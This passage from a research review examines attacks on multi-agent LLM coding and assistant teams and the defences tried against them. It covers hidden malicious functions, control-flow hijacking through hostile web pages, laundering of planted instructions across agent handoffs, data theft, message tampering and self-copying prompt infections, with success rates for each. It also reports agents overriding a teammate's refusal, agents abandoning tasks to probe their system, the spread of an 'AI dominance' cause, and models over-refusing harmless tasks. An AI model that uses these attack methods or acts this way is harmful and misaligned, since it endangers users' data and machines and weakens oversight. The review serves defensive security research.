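The main results all use the model that was easiest to exploit, so the 93% figure overstates the danger for ChatDev users with other models. Still, every model in the table refused or delivered a harmless program in less than a fifth of cases.

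The malicious user didn't need to know much about programming either. The full attack had a summary of the secret task, a fuller description, and some instructions about code. With the summary alone, the success rate fell by 33 percentage points in the malicious-user case and 17 in the malicious-agent case, but it stayed above 54% in both. The description made more difference than the code instructions. These results support Wang and colleagues' worry that such teams lower the skill needed to make malicious software, because the agents can supply most of the programming.

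### A defence made of instructions

The defence consists of additional instructions that forbid programs from sending private information elsewhere, opening unrelated web addresses, showing unrelated advertisements, copying themselves, or deleting files after encrypting them or locking the screen. An agent that finds such code must point it out and remove it, or stop work.

Where these rules should go depends on whether the user or the agents are malicious. Wang and colleagues put them in the agents' role prompts to defend against malicious users, which cut attack success rates by 73 percentage points for ChatDev, 40 for MetaGPT and 49 for AgentVerse. An attacker who has compromised the agents already controls their role prompts, so for that case the researchers added the rules to the user's request. This cut success rates by 45 points for ChatDev, 42 for AgentVerse and only 7 for MetaGPT.

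Wang and colleagues' conjecture about who receives the request would explain MetaGPT's result. If the request goes only to the Product Manager, so do the user's rules, and a compromised Engineer may never read them. This arrangement seems to keep a malicious user's instructions from the programmer, but it would also block an innocent user's warning. The drop of 7 points is also only about 34 of 480 programs, fewer than the number of grades people might dispute, so it may not reflect much improvement.

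Giving the rules only to agents in the most important phase protected against a malicious user nearly as well as giving them to every agent. That phase was design for MetaGPT, testing for ChatDev and coding for AgentVerse. The MetaGPT result gives the conjecture some further support, since the design agents handle the request first.

Two features of the test make the defence look better. The rules closely match the 12 harmful behaviours tested, so the team was warned about almost exactly the attacks it faced, whereas a real attacker could choose a behaviour outside that list. The study's six measures also don't include how well defended teams handle honest requests. The rules forbid sending what a user types off the computer through any channel, so a team that followed them strictly would be safer partly because it couldn't build ordinary software such as a contact form or email program.

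An and colleagues found similarly uneven results for a defence that repeats the original task to the agents. In one test on MetaGPT, it cut the success rate of hijackings from 79% to 10% but raised that of information theft from 60% to 72%. They think it backfired against theft because the attacker's aim was embedded in the legitimate task, so repeating the task reinforced that aim.

### Would one agent have done the same?

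A malicious user who asks a team of agents for spyware and gets it may only have misused a language model. By the counterfactual test, this is a collaboration failure only if one agent with the same model would have complied less often, and Wang and colleagues didn't test an agent working alone. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of agent teams, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that reproducing a known weakness inside a team doesn't show that the team caused it.

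A single agent might well comply often with requests for harmful code. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) cite their own unpublished test of 13 coding models. The models refused nearly all requests for information about harmful topics but refused less often when asked to write the corresponding harmful programs. The gap in refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. Young and Moody also reviewed 13 public collections of requests for malicious code and found that refusal rates from different collections aren't comparable, so a single-agent rate from one of them can't be compared with ChatDev's 93%.

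The choice of framework affected the malicious-user results, because the same model and the same requests gave rates of 93%, 71% and 45%. Without a rate for GPT-4o-mini alone, these results don't show whether any of the teams was worse than a single agent. If the model alone would have complied 95% of the time, all three teams made misuse harder, MetaGPT by a wide margin, but if it would have complied 40% of the time, they all made misuse easier.

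Tian and colleagues compared single models with ChatDev on their openly harmful requests. GPT-4 alone gave fully harmful answers to 20.8% of them, and ChatDev running on GPT-4 gave them to 38.9%. With GPT-3.5, the figures were 15.3% and 40.3%. They attribute the difference partly to a domino effect, in which one agent's compliance leads the others to comply. But they gave ChatDev up to ten conversational steps to produce a harmful answer and the single model only five. A "fully harmful" answer also had to be detailed, and ChatDev is designed to turn short requests into complete programs and documents. The gap in how often the systems failed to refuse was much smaller with GPT-3.5, at 88.9% of requests for the model alone and 98.6% for ChatDev. ChatDev may have been somewhat more willing to comply, but a good part of the increase in fully harmful answers probably came from its thoroughness.

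With an innocent user, the right comparison is a single agent that an attacker has compromised. It has no sound teammates to object, so a team could be safer once a compromise has happened. However, a team gives the attacker more agents to compromise. Suppose that each of seven agents, all from different suppliers, has a 1% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least one is compromised is

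1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 6.8%.

The team would be as safe as a single agent with the same 1% risk only if it let the harmful function through in at most about 15% of those cases. Without the defence, none of the three frameworks came close to that limit. However, the published rates are for the worst combinations, and a compromised design agent in ChatDev had almost no effect. If one supplier writes all the role prompts, as in the original ChatDev, the risks aren't independent and this calculation doesn't apply.

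### The nearest tests on 2026 models

The closest experiments from 2026 each change something important, so they don't settle whether Wang and colleagues' rates still hold.

*AECP* (2026) tested coding teams running on Claude Opus 4.6, in which one compromised worker tried to get its teammates to add a harmful change to their code. In a team that could exchange messages freely, the instruction reached an uncompromised worker in 19 of 20 cases, and an uncompromised worker adopted it in 8 of the 20. The researchers ran each case three times and counted adoption if it happened in any run, so the rate per run could be as low as 8 in 60, or 13%. The adoption count also excludes harmful code that the compromised worker wrote itself, which would count as a successful attack in Wang and colleagues' test. The result still shows that agents running on a fairly recent model will sometimes add a harmful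 change because a teammate asked them to.

McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, compromised the Engineer in a simplified MetaGPT and told it to plant subtle bugs. The team's HumanEval score fell from 97.6% to 43.9% with the largest Qwen 3.5 model tested (27 billion parameters), but didn't fall with the smallest (0.8 billion). As in the Llama results, more capable models were more dangerous when compromised. But when the researchers added a tester whose report went to a final "fixer" agent, the compromised 27-billion-parameter team scored 97.0%, almost its normal level. All the agents ran on the same model, so the fixer didn't need to be more capable than the saboteur to repair the damage.

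This encouraging result may not carry over to hidden functions. An agent can find a planted bug by comparing the code with the request, but the spying calculator does the requested job correctly, so the fixer would have to question the extra code. HumanEval's short problems also leave few places to hide an extra function. The fixer is the last agent to change the code, so an attacker who could choose would probably compromise the fixer instead of the Engineer.

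The most encouraging results on malicious users are for single agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in Claude Code, its coding tool, much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, though it also refuses more legitimate ones. Claude Sonnet 4's 87.5% in the ChatDev test may therefore be well out of date for the newest Claude models. A team of agents could still weaken this protection by splitting up the job, because a programmer agent that receives only one harmless-looking piece has less reason to refuse than an agent that sees the whole request.

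Better refusals are less helpful when the user is innocent, because the user's request is harmless. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) recommends treating all software written by agents as possibly compromised until independent evidence shows otherwise. For the body-mass calculator, that evidence could be a record of its network traffic, since it has no need to send email.

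## Outside content that redirects the team

The attackers in the previous section had to be the user or have access to the agents' role prompts to plant hidden functions. A third kind of attacker only has to write a web page or file that the team will read. In 2025, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov showed that such content could make teams built with AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT run an attacker's code. This attack is called *control-flow hijacking* because it changes the team's control flow, which is the order in which its agents act and what each one is asked to do.

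Control-flow hijacking is easy to confuse with two better-known attacks. In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and talks a model into breaking its own safety rules. In ordinary prompt injection, the user is innocent, and planted text makes the agent that reads it misuse its own tools. For example, an email assistant might open a message and then forward the whole inbox to a stranger. In control-flow hijacking, the agent that reads the planted text may have no dangerous tools itself, and needs only to pass the text on to a team where another agent has them.

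### From web page to running code

Suppose a user asks Magentic-One for a body-mass calculator that uses the formula on a particular web page, and an attacker controls that page. The Orchestrator sends the browser agent to read it. Instead of the formula, the page contains text that looks like an error report and offers some code as the fix. The browser agent passes this on to the Orchestrator, which now has a report that the work has stalled and a suggested fix. The Orchestrator sends the code to the ComputerTerminal, which runs it.

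Every agent here has done roughly what it was built to do. But a team's status reports and the content it reads are in the same stream of text, so the Orchestrator cannot reliably tell whether "the page would not open" is the browser agent's own observation or a sentence that the page's author wrote.

This is another case of the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a trusted party into using its authority on their behalf, as when a hotel receptionist opens a room for a caller pretending to be the guest. In the calculator example, neither the web page nor the browser agent can run code, but the Orchestrator can have code run, so the page's author exploits the Orchestrator's authority. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes agents as confused deputies that launder malicious data from other agents. Once an agent passes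 on suspicious text from a website, it looks like a teammate's finding to the next agent.

### How often it worked

Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen with three orchestrators (round-robin, selector and Magentic-One), along with CrewAI and MetaGPT. The agents ran on four models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They ran each variant of the attack ten times.

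With GPT-4o, hostile web pages led the team to run malicious code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. For some combinations of model and orchestrator, the attack worked every time. Averaged over the four models, the rates for web pages were about 67%, 70% and 77% with AutoGen's three orchestrators, 53% with CrewAI and 48.5% with MetaGPT. The March 2025 version of the paper gives a lower headline range of 45% to 64%, which doesn't match its own results for individual models, apparently because AutoGen's averages for web pages and local files are swapped.

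A variant that succeeds in nine of only ten runs could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%, so the order of the frameworks deserves little weight. The finding that the attack often works doesn't depend on that order.

An attack on control flow can still work in the round-robin arrangement, even though no model chooses who goes next. The executor gets its turn anyway, and by then it can see at least part of what the reading agent retrieved. The planted text can therefore change what the executor does without changing the order of turns.

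Triedman and colleagues compared the hijacking attacks with two baselines, a direct request for the harmful action and older prompt injections. Hijacking succeeded even where individual agents resisted direct and indirect injection, so disguising an attack as a status report can work where a plain instruction fails. But the baselines don't include a single agent with all the team's tools, so they can't show that collaboration caused the failures. A single agent with a browser and a terminal might have run the code too.

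### A refusal is only another message

Some of the paper's most worrying evidence comes from traces of individual runs in which an agent recognised the danger or refused to take part, and the team went ahead anyway. One of these refusals came from a baseline run with an ordinary injection, so the problem isn't confined to text disguised as a status report.

A likely explanation is that the orchestrator treats an agent's refusal as a reason to try another agent. When a model working alone refuses, nothing further happens, but in a team the refusal goes to the orchestrator as another status report, and the orchestrator's job is to get past obstacles. None of the five questions on Magentic-One's progress ledger is about whether the next step is safe.

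In another case, the team came across the hostile file while doing other work, without anyone directing it there, and the file hijacked the team. This weakens the common advice to point agents only at trusted sources, because a coding team searching a project folder for a missing module will open files that its user has never looked at, including files that came with someone else's package.

These are single traces, so they don't show how often a refusal fails to stop a team. They do show that the refusal rate of an agent tested alone isn't the rate at which its team will refrain from the harmful action. For the two rates to match, someone has to make the agent's refusal binding on the other agents.

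### Secure agents in an insecure team

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested whether securing each agent is enough to make a team safe. They used CaMeL, one of the stricter defences for single agents, which splits an agent into two models. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that sets which tools the agent will use and when. The second model has no tools and handles any outside text. Instructions planted in that text can affect what the second model writes, but they can't add a step to the program.

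The team had three agents: an orchestrator, one that queried a database and one that sent notifications. Each ran on GPT-5.2 with its own CaMeL protection. The user asked the team to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. Someone had planted an instruction in the database to also email the data to an outside address.

The attack changed the program written by the notification agent, but not those written by the orchestrator and the database agent. The orchestrator had included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its message to the notification agent, which took that message as the user's request. The notification agent's planning model treated the instruction as legitimate and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

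They also proved that the gap is general for teams whose agents call other agents as tools. By their definition, an agent or team has *control-flow integrity* if its tool calls stay within a plan determined only by the user's request and other trusted information. They claim that a team of two or more agents lacks this property if any of its tools returns untrusted data, even when every agent has the property individually. The proof considers two cases for an agent *A* that has such a tool.

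1. *A* has an agent below it. Some request will lead *A* to use the tool and then put the result in its instruction to that agent. The lower agent's plan now depends on untrusted data.
2. *A* has an agent above it. Some request will lead the upper agent to call *A*, receive the result, and call *A* again with an instruction that contains it. Now *A*'s own plan depends on untrusted data.

The proof assumes that the agents are flexible enough to follow such requests, as most useful teams are. It shows that a bad request exists, but not that one is likely. In practice, securing each agent separately with CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% with no added defence to 0.2%, across five models and 949 attacked tasks per model. All the attacks that still succeeded did so at a handoff.

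Protecting agents individually also stops attacks that require one agent to misuse its own tools. But the benchmark's attacks came from a test designed for single agents, and an attacker who knew about the gap between agents would target it, so the 0.2% figure may understate the risk.

### Strong orchestrators, weak readers

Teams often mix models, with an expensive one in charge and cheaper ones doing the reading. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) studied how this mix affects an attack that steals data without running any code. A company's orchestrator directs one agent that queries a staff database and another that sends email. The attacker can't see the private table of Social Security numbers, but plants text in the public one. When an employee with full access asks something harmless, such as which department Mark works in, the database agent reads the planted text, fetches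 the private numbers and tells the orchestrator to send them on, which it does through the email agent.

Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 trials on each of five models from 2025. When the attacker didn't know how the database was organised, the attack succeeded about once in 7 to 9 questions with GPT-4.1-mini, once in 14 to 20 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and once in 34 to 56 with GPT-4.1. It worked once in 3,000 trials with o4-mini and never with Claude Sonnet 4. These rates are much lower than those for code execution in 2025, partly because several agents had to go wrong in sequence. But Naik and colleagues point out that even one success in 500 would lead to a leak within about five days at a company of 100 people.

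Another test combined the most and least resistant models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini below it, the attack succeeded once in every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so Sonnet 4 never saw the wording that might have led it to resist. When the roles were reversed and Sonnet 4 did the reading, the attack succeeded at most once in 84 questions and failed completely in four of six conditions.

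Naik and colleagues also compared the database agent working alone with the same agent under an orchestrator. The comparison required changing the attacker's goal to copying the private data into the public table. Sonnet 4 never did this alone, but under an orchestrator it did so about once in 78 questions on the smallest database and about once in 450 to 500 on the larger ones. GPT-4.1 also became easier to attack, with one success in every 167 to 250 questions alone and one in every 42 to 63 under an orchestrator. Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly harder to attack. A model's record alone was a poor predictor of its record under an orchestrator.

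### Have newer models outgrown the attack?

Trail of Bits has reproduced the attack from the 2025 results in Google's Agent Development Kit, where the web agent can hand a task straight to the agent that runs code. The 2025 results themselves may be outdated because they came from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. In one Trail of Bits demonstration, a hostile page got its text saved as a lasting user preference, and the hijacking happened later, when the user asked about a different page. A separate security check failed because it inspected only one of the routes outside text could take into the system. The demonstrations do not include success rates.

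Several later measurements still use old models. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), an attack on Magentic-One using a planted text got code to run about 58% of the time with GPT-4o and 54% with GPT-4o-mini. This supports the original finding but doesn't cover newer models. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) treats rerouting by the orchestrator as a separate class of attack. It also reports that injection between agents succeeded 31% of the time in a team of six agents analysing financial documents. That figure is the highest rate among the three models tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B), and the only one the paper reported.

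Peters-Gill and colleagues ran a better test of the objection. They took a well-known single-agent benchmark with tasks in email, banking, messaging and travel, and divided its tools among small teams of agents, each with an orchestrator. They also planted instructions in the material the agents read.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no added defence | Attacks that succeeded, each agent secured with CaMeL |
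|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two newest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, did far better than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is the strongest evidence for the sceptic. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's low figure probably reflects its limited ability, since it completed only 27.8% of the ordinary tasks even without an attack. A model that can't finish the user's task will often fail at the attacker's too. Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks, so its 1.5% is hard to generalize to everyday use.

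Neither explanation applies to GPT-5.5, since it completed 86.6% of the ordinary tasks. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking its attack success rate of zero as proof of immunity. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, whereas a real attacker can keep changing the text until it works. A large red-teaming exercise that adapted its attacks in this way succeeded against every leading model it tested.

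Using a newer model isn't much protection by itself. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested agents working alone on online-shopping tasks. Instructions planted in what the agents read succeeded 62.2% of the time with Gemini 3 Pro, 42.9% with GPT-5.4 and 0.0% with Claude Opus 4.6, all far newer than GPT-4o. The attacks had been tuned against GPT-5.1, which may have made Claude look safer than it is, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. How easily a 2026 team can be hijacked seems to depend heavily on which company's model it uses.

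### When the planted text gives no orders

Newer models resist hijacking partly because they have learned to ignore commands in places where commands don't belong. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested planted text that contains no command. They ran the tests on two products that developers use, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can both delegate work to smaller models. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 was in charge and Claude Haiku 4.5 did the reading. Codex used two sizes of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra.

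The agents had to answer simple questions about invented facts by searching a folder of records. The genuine record was always there, but Wang and Mannby had added forged ones that supported the wrong answer. A careful reader could spot each forgery because it was dated before the record it claimed to correct and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

An explicit instruction to automated readers failed everywhere it was tried, but the forged records worked at least some of the time. The table shows how many of 180 questions each arrangement got wrong in the attacker's favour.

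| Product and forgery | Strong model alone | Cheaper model alone | Strong model delegating to cheaper one | Strong model delegating to its equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, a senior archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, a senior archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegation did damage when a less careful model read the evidence for a strong one. Two strong models together did about as well as one. Opus 5 noticed the missing reference line in all 180 trials when it opened the five forged documents itself. When Haiku read them instead, its reports mentioned the problem in only 96 of 180 trials. Opus accepted the false answer in 21 of those 96 trials and in 54 of the 84 where the report didn't mention the problem.

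Wang and Mannby slightly overstate their result when they conclude that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent. With the five forged documents, the Claude team made 75 errors, compared with Haiku's 136, so having Opus in charge prevented many errors. Strong models can also be fooled when they work alone. A forged correction notice fooled GPT-5.6 Sol on 172 of 180 questions.

The experiment also did not involve running malicious code. The attack led to a wrong choice between two answers, and Wang and Mannby forced the main agent to delegate, which in Claude Code meant removing its access to the files. The attack didn't work in a code repository, where an agent can check a claim with one quick search. That is good news for software teams, but only for claims they can check in the repository. A forged note about how an outside service behaves, or which version of a package is safe, would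 be harder to check from inside the project.

### Default settings and isolated machines

The other two objections to the 2025 study concern its setup. Triedman and colleagues used the frameworks' default settings, which a careful company would change, for instance by having a person approve each command. That objection is reasonable for careful companies, but these frameworks appeal to people who want agents to work unsupervised, and many of them will keep the defaults. Trail of Bits judged in July 2025 that most frameworks weren't secure enough by default. Human approval can also fail, because the person has to recognise a bad command and may see only the orchestrator's harmless-sounding explanation of why the team needs it.

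Developers can run agents' code in a sealed-off container, which limits the harm and would turn many takeovers of a user's machine into a nuisance. But the container doesn't protect what is inside it. Triedman and colleagues point out that hijacked teams can send sensitive data out of a container, and a software team's container has to hold at least the source code the team is working on. The theft of Social Security numbers in Naik and colleagues' experiment needed no code execution, only an agent with permission to send email.

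## Altered messages and self-copying instructions

An attacker who can't get a team of agents to read a hostile web page may still be able to attack through the messages the agents send each other. The attacker can alter a message in transit, which can make the team fail even when every agent is working correctly. The attacker can also introduce an instruction that tells each agent to repeat it to the next, so that it spreads through the team.

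### Messages altered on the way

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker who can change only the messages going to one agent. The attacker knows the team's task but not how the team is organised or which models it uses. The attacker uses a language model to read each intercepted message, judge how well the last attempt worked, and write a new instruction for the victim. Huang and colleagues also altered messages in their resilience tests, but to introduce mistakes rather than to produce one particular result.

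On coding tasks, the attacker tried to insert a function that lists the files in the user's folders. On multiple-choice questions, the attacker tried to shift the answer forward by four letters, for example from B to F. An attack succeeded if the function or the shifted letter appeared in the team's final answer. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, in teams built with AutoGen or Camel.

| Structure | HumanEval code, AutoGen | HumanEval code, Camel | Biology questions, AutoGen |
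|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three agents | 95.2% | 97.6% | 93.1% |
| Tree | 90.4% | 94.7% | 40.7% |
| Everyone talks to everyone | 96.3% | 96.2% | 43.9% |
| Random links | 82.6% | 76.5% | 51.5% |

He and colleagues conclude that chains are the most vulnerable, because every later agent depends on the one the attacker has reached, and that discussion lets uncompromised agents object. The biology column fits this conclusion, but the code columns mostly don't, since the chain and the fully connected group were about equally vulnerable. Other agents can easily see that F is a wrong answer to a question with four options, but they have little reason to object to an extra function that leaves the requested program working.

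The effect also depended on the victim's place in the team. In AutoGen's fully connected group, altering the messages sent to the second of three speakers changed 43.9% of the biology answers, while altering those sent to the last speaker changed 95.3%.

He and colleagues also attacked MetaGPT and ChatDev. On HumanEval, the attack on MetaGPT succeeded 75.7% of the time when it altered the Engineer's incoming messages, and 90% to 98% of the time when it altered those of the Product Manager, Architect or Project Manager. In ChatDev, the attack never worked through the chief executive or chief product officer, but it worked 52.7% of the time through the chief technology officer and 60.1% through the programmer. ChatDev fixes the goal and output of each phase, so a design agent probably has nowhere to put the extra function. Wang and colleagues also had almost no success when they compromised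 ChatDev's design agents.

On a set of small software projects, the attack on MetaGPT succeeded every time, whichever agent it went through. The set probably had only 11 projects, because the ChatDev percentages for it (45.4% and 63.6%) look like 5 and 7 out of 11. With so few projects, the 100% success rate is less serious than it sounds.

### Newer models, and who could do this

In *MIRROR*, Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the attack from its published description, because the original code wasn't available, and tested it on newer models. With Gemma 4 and no defence, it succeeded on every coding task in AutoGen, whatever the structure. Against MetaGPT running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it succeeded on 90% of HumanEval and all of MBPP. The tests assumed a worst-case attacker and used a reconstructed attack, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that the attack still worked on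 newer models.

The safety ranking of structures did not hold across frameworks. On general-knowledge questions, the chain was AutoGen's safest structure (20.1%) but Camel's most dangerous by far (89.8%, against 1.4% for a tree). A developer who picks a tree over a chain because of the 2025 results is relying on a ranking that may reverse in another framework.

ChatDev normally runs as one program on one computer, so an attacker who could rewrite its messages would probably control the computer already. Message tampering is a more realistic threat when agents belong to different companies or communicate through a commercial relay. Encrypting the connection doesn't protect against the relay itself, which has to decrypt each message before sending it on. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that communication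 between agents typically lacks cryptographic authentication, so an altered message can pass as a legitimate task.

The standard remedy is a digital signature, which reveals any change made after the sender signed. But every agent then needs secret keys, which someone has to issue, store and replace, and agents are prone to leaking secrets. Lun and colleagues propose a substitute for teams that can't manage keys. The sender uses five routes. Three carry the whole message, and two carry only a short fingerprint of it. The recipient accepts the message if at least three fingerprints agree. Because the scheme relies on a majority vote, attacks succeeded 0% of the time when the attacker held two routes and 100% when the attacker held three.

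The scheme therefore depends on the routes being independent. Five routes through one provider give no protection against that provider, and in the experiments all five shared one backend. Lun and colleagues say that signatures are the better choice where the keys already exist. A third option, having another language model judge every message, used 35 times as many tokens with MetaGPT and wrongly blocked up to 44.2% of harmless outputs in Camel.

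These checks don't help if the sender itself has picked up a bad instruction. The signature will be valid and all five fingerprints will match, because the message arrives exactly as the agent wrote it.

### How an instruction copies itself

An ordinary planted instruction affects the agent that reads it, and perhaps the next one. A self-copying instruction also asks to be passed on. For it to get through a handoff, three things have to happen: the agent obeys it, the agent repeats it in its own output, and the repeated text still works once the framework or another agent has summarised it. If *o*, *r* and *s* are the chances of each, given that the ones before it happened, then the chance of getting through one handoff is

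*q* = *o* × *r* × *s*,

and the chance of getting through *n* handoffs in a row is *qⁿ*, if every handoff is alike.

If each of the three has a 90% chance, *q* is about 73%. In a chain of five agents where the first has already taken in the instruction, the chance that it reaches the second agent is 73%, the third 53%, the fourth 39% and the last 28%. If the summaries get terser and *s* drops to 50%, *q* falls to about 41%, and the chance of reaching the last agent falls to less than 3%. Small losses at each step compound, so they matter much more in a long chain than in a short one. The attacker may not need to reach the last agent, only the one that can run code.

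The 73% is invented, but it is close to one measured rate. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) followed self-copying instructions between personal-assistant agents for up to five handoffs. When each agent had to write the instruction out again, the instruction survived 74% of handoffs and became vaguer and less commanding along the way. It survived 86% of handoffs when the agents passed on a link, and 96% when they passed on a ready-made file. At 96%, the chance of surviving four handoffs is 85%. The formula is only rough. At 74%, it predicts an average of 2.2 handoffs before the chain breaks or reaches the five-handoff limit, but the real chains averaged 3.0.

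*s* is weak partly because each agent summarizes the previous agent's summary, a practice developers have other reasons to drop. According to *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), this practice causes most of the information loss along a chain of handoffs, and writing every summary from the original record removes that loss. Doing so would have kept the kilograms in the calculator's design, but it would presumably also expose every agent directly to any hostile text in the record.

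In a group chat, every agent sees the original message rather than a version relayed along a chain, so the instruction can reach the last agent even if all the agents in between ignore it.

### The first experiments, in 2024

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) gave the first systematic account of self-copying instructions in a team of agents with tools. Lee and Tiwari planted the instructions in emails, PDFs and web pages. One agent read the document, and the others, such as a summariser, an editor and a writer, refined the output in turn. In the most elaborate attack, an agent with database access added private records to the copied text, and when the text reached a coding agent, that agent wrote a program to send the records out. The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

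Success rates for the self-copying text were about 20% lower when agents saw only part of the earlier conversation than when they saw all of it, as expected from the chain argument. Lee and Tiwari also tested a version that told the first agent to pass on an order but didn't ask for further copies. This version had trouble spreading past two agents when they saw only partial histories. With full histories, self-copying mattered less, and it hindered data theft by larger teams because agents had to copy a long text correctly as well as steal the data.

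GPT-3.5 resisted the attack better than GPT-4o overall, partly because it was less able to carry it out. When attacks failed, GPT-4o had ignored the planted text in 66% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5. Attacks on GPT-3.5 more often failed because the model did nothing or made an error. The small Llama model's limited ability protected it in much the same way in ChatDev.

Lee and Tiwari also tried *labelling*, in which the framework puts the sender's name in front of every message so that the recipient knows it came from another agent and not from the user. On its own, this lowered the attack success rate by only 5%. This is unsurprising, because a message in which the browser agent repeats an attacker's words is still correctly labelled "browser agent", and the label doesn't show where the words came from.

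Labels worked much better when combined with other defenses. Combining them with a rule against changing the user's instructions reduced the attack success rate to 3%. Combining them with a special symbol that marks agents' text reduced it to zero, although 76% of attacks succeeded against the symbol alone once Lee and Tiwari had found a way around it. They wrote all their attacks by hand and expected automatically generated ones to be more effective, so I would not treat the zero as strong evidence that the combination is secure.

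### Warnings, planted memories and their cost

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) studied what a team of agents loses by defending itself. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents with different jobs. Atlas managed the project, and Deng, the robot engineer, wrote and ran the code that moved the chemicals. After the agents had processed two ordinary messages, the experimenters sent one of the other five, chosen at random, a malicious instruction meant to make the robot mix something that would explode. They excluded Atlas because of its authority, and Deng because it would probably have carried out the instruction without passing it on.

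The instruction could therefore do damage only by spreading from agent to agent. In one run without a defence, an agent named Faraday told Curie that an urgent customer order took priority. Curie told Atlas that the real research was suspended, Atlas had Deng prepare the robot, and Deng ran the code. Each agent put the request in its own words, which made it sound like normal business. The third condition for spread is therefore easier to meet than it looks, because only the meaning of the instruction has to survive a summary.

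Peigné and colleagues tested two kinds of defence, each in a passive and an active form. *Warning instructions* in the role prompt told agents to beware of suspicious messages and, in the active form, to work against their spread as well. *Planted memories*, which the researchers call vaccines, gave each agent a false memory of refusing a malicious request and, in the active form, of alerting its colleagues too. The remembered request was different from the one used in the actual attack, such as a request to ship the laboratory's microscope to an outside address.

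The researchers tested each defence in 180 runs, 36 on each of five OpenAI models from 2024 or earlier, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. To measure cooperation, they gave agents from earlier runs harmless but unusual requests.

| Defence | Runs that ended in an explosion | Harmless unusual requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 of 180 (23.3%) | 87.1% |
| Passive warning | 23 (12.8%) | 52.3% |
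| Active warning | 22 (12.2%) | 60.7% |
| Passive memory | 30 (16.7%) | 87.5% |
| Active memory | 18 (10.0%) | 87.6% |

The warnings roughly halved the explosions but made the agents much less likely to carry out other agents' requests. This trade-off was sharpest for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Either warning cut its explosions from 7 in 36 runs to none, but its acceptance of unusual requests fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with the passive warning and 16.7% with the active one.

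Planted memories barely reduced cooperation, so the "tax" in the paper's title applies to the warnings. The active memory also had the fewest explosions, but the difference from the active warning was only four runs out of 180, too small to mean much. Results for individual models were also erratic. Warnings made GPT-3.5 Turbo worse, raising explosions from 5 runs to 10 with one warning and 12 with the other. GPT-4o-mini blew up the laboratory in half its runs with or without the passive memory.

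The cooperation score is a rough measure of what a team loses because it records whether an agent goes along with an odd request, not whether the team finishes its research. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that the two may not match. Some wariness about odd requests is healthy, but real customers make them often, and a programmer agent that turned down three in four would be hard to work with.

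### Copying in a team that writes software

The evidence on altered messages comes partly from software teams. Both studies attacked MetaGPT, and He and colleagues also attacked ChatDev. Most of the evidence on self-copying instructions comes from other settings. Lee and Tiwari's agents processed documents, and the *AgentWorm* agents were personal assistants. Peigné and colleagues say agents might behave differently in software engineering teams.

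The rates above may not apply to a coding team, where they could be higher or lower. ChatDev passes on only the agreed solution at the end of each phase, which would often drop a stray instruction. But software teams also share files, and the text in a file stays the same each time an agent reads it.

The closest test is *Mind Viruses* (2026), by Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues. Six agents shared a coding project, a folder of files and a private messaging tool. The experimenters gave one agent a role prompt urging it to convert the others to a cause. They counted another agent as converted if it later promoted the cause in its own memory file. Some causes were harmless, such as whale welfare, and others were not, such as AI dominance over humans.

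The harmful cause spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless causes spread much more widely. A team of Haiku agents that had been writing code took up whale conservation and started a project to preserve whale sounds. In one run with the harmful cause, agents abandoned their task and began probing the system they were running on.

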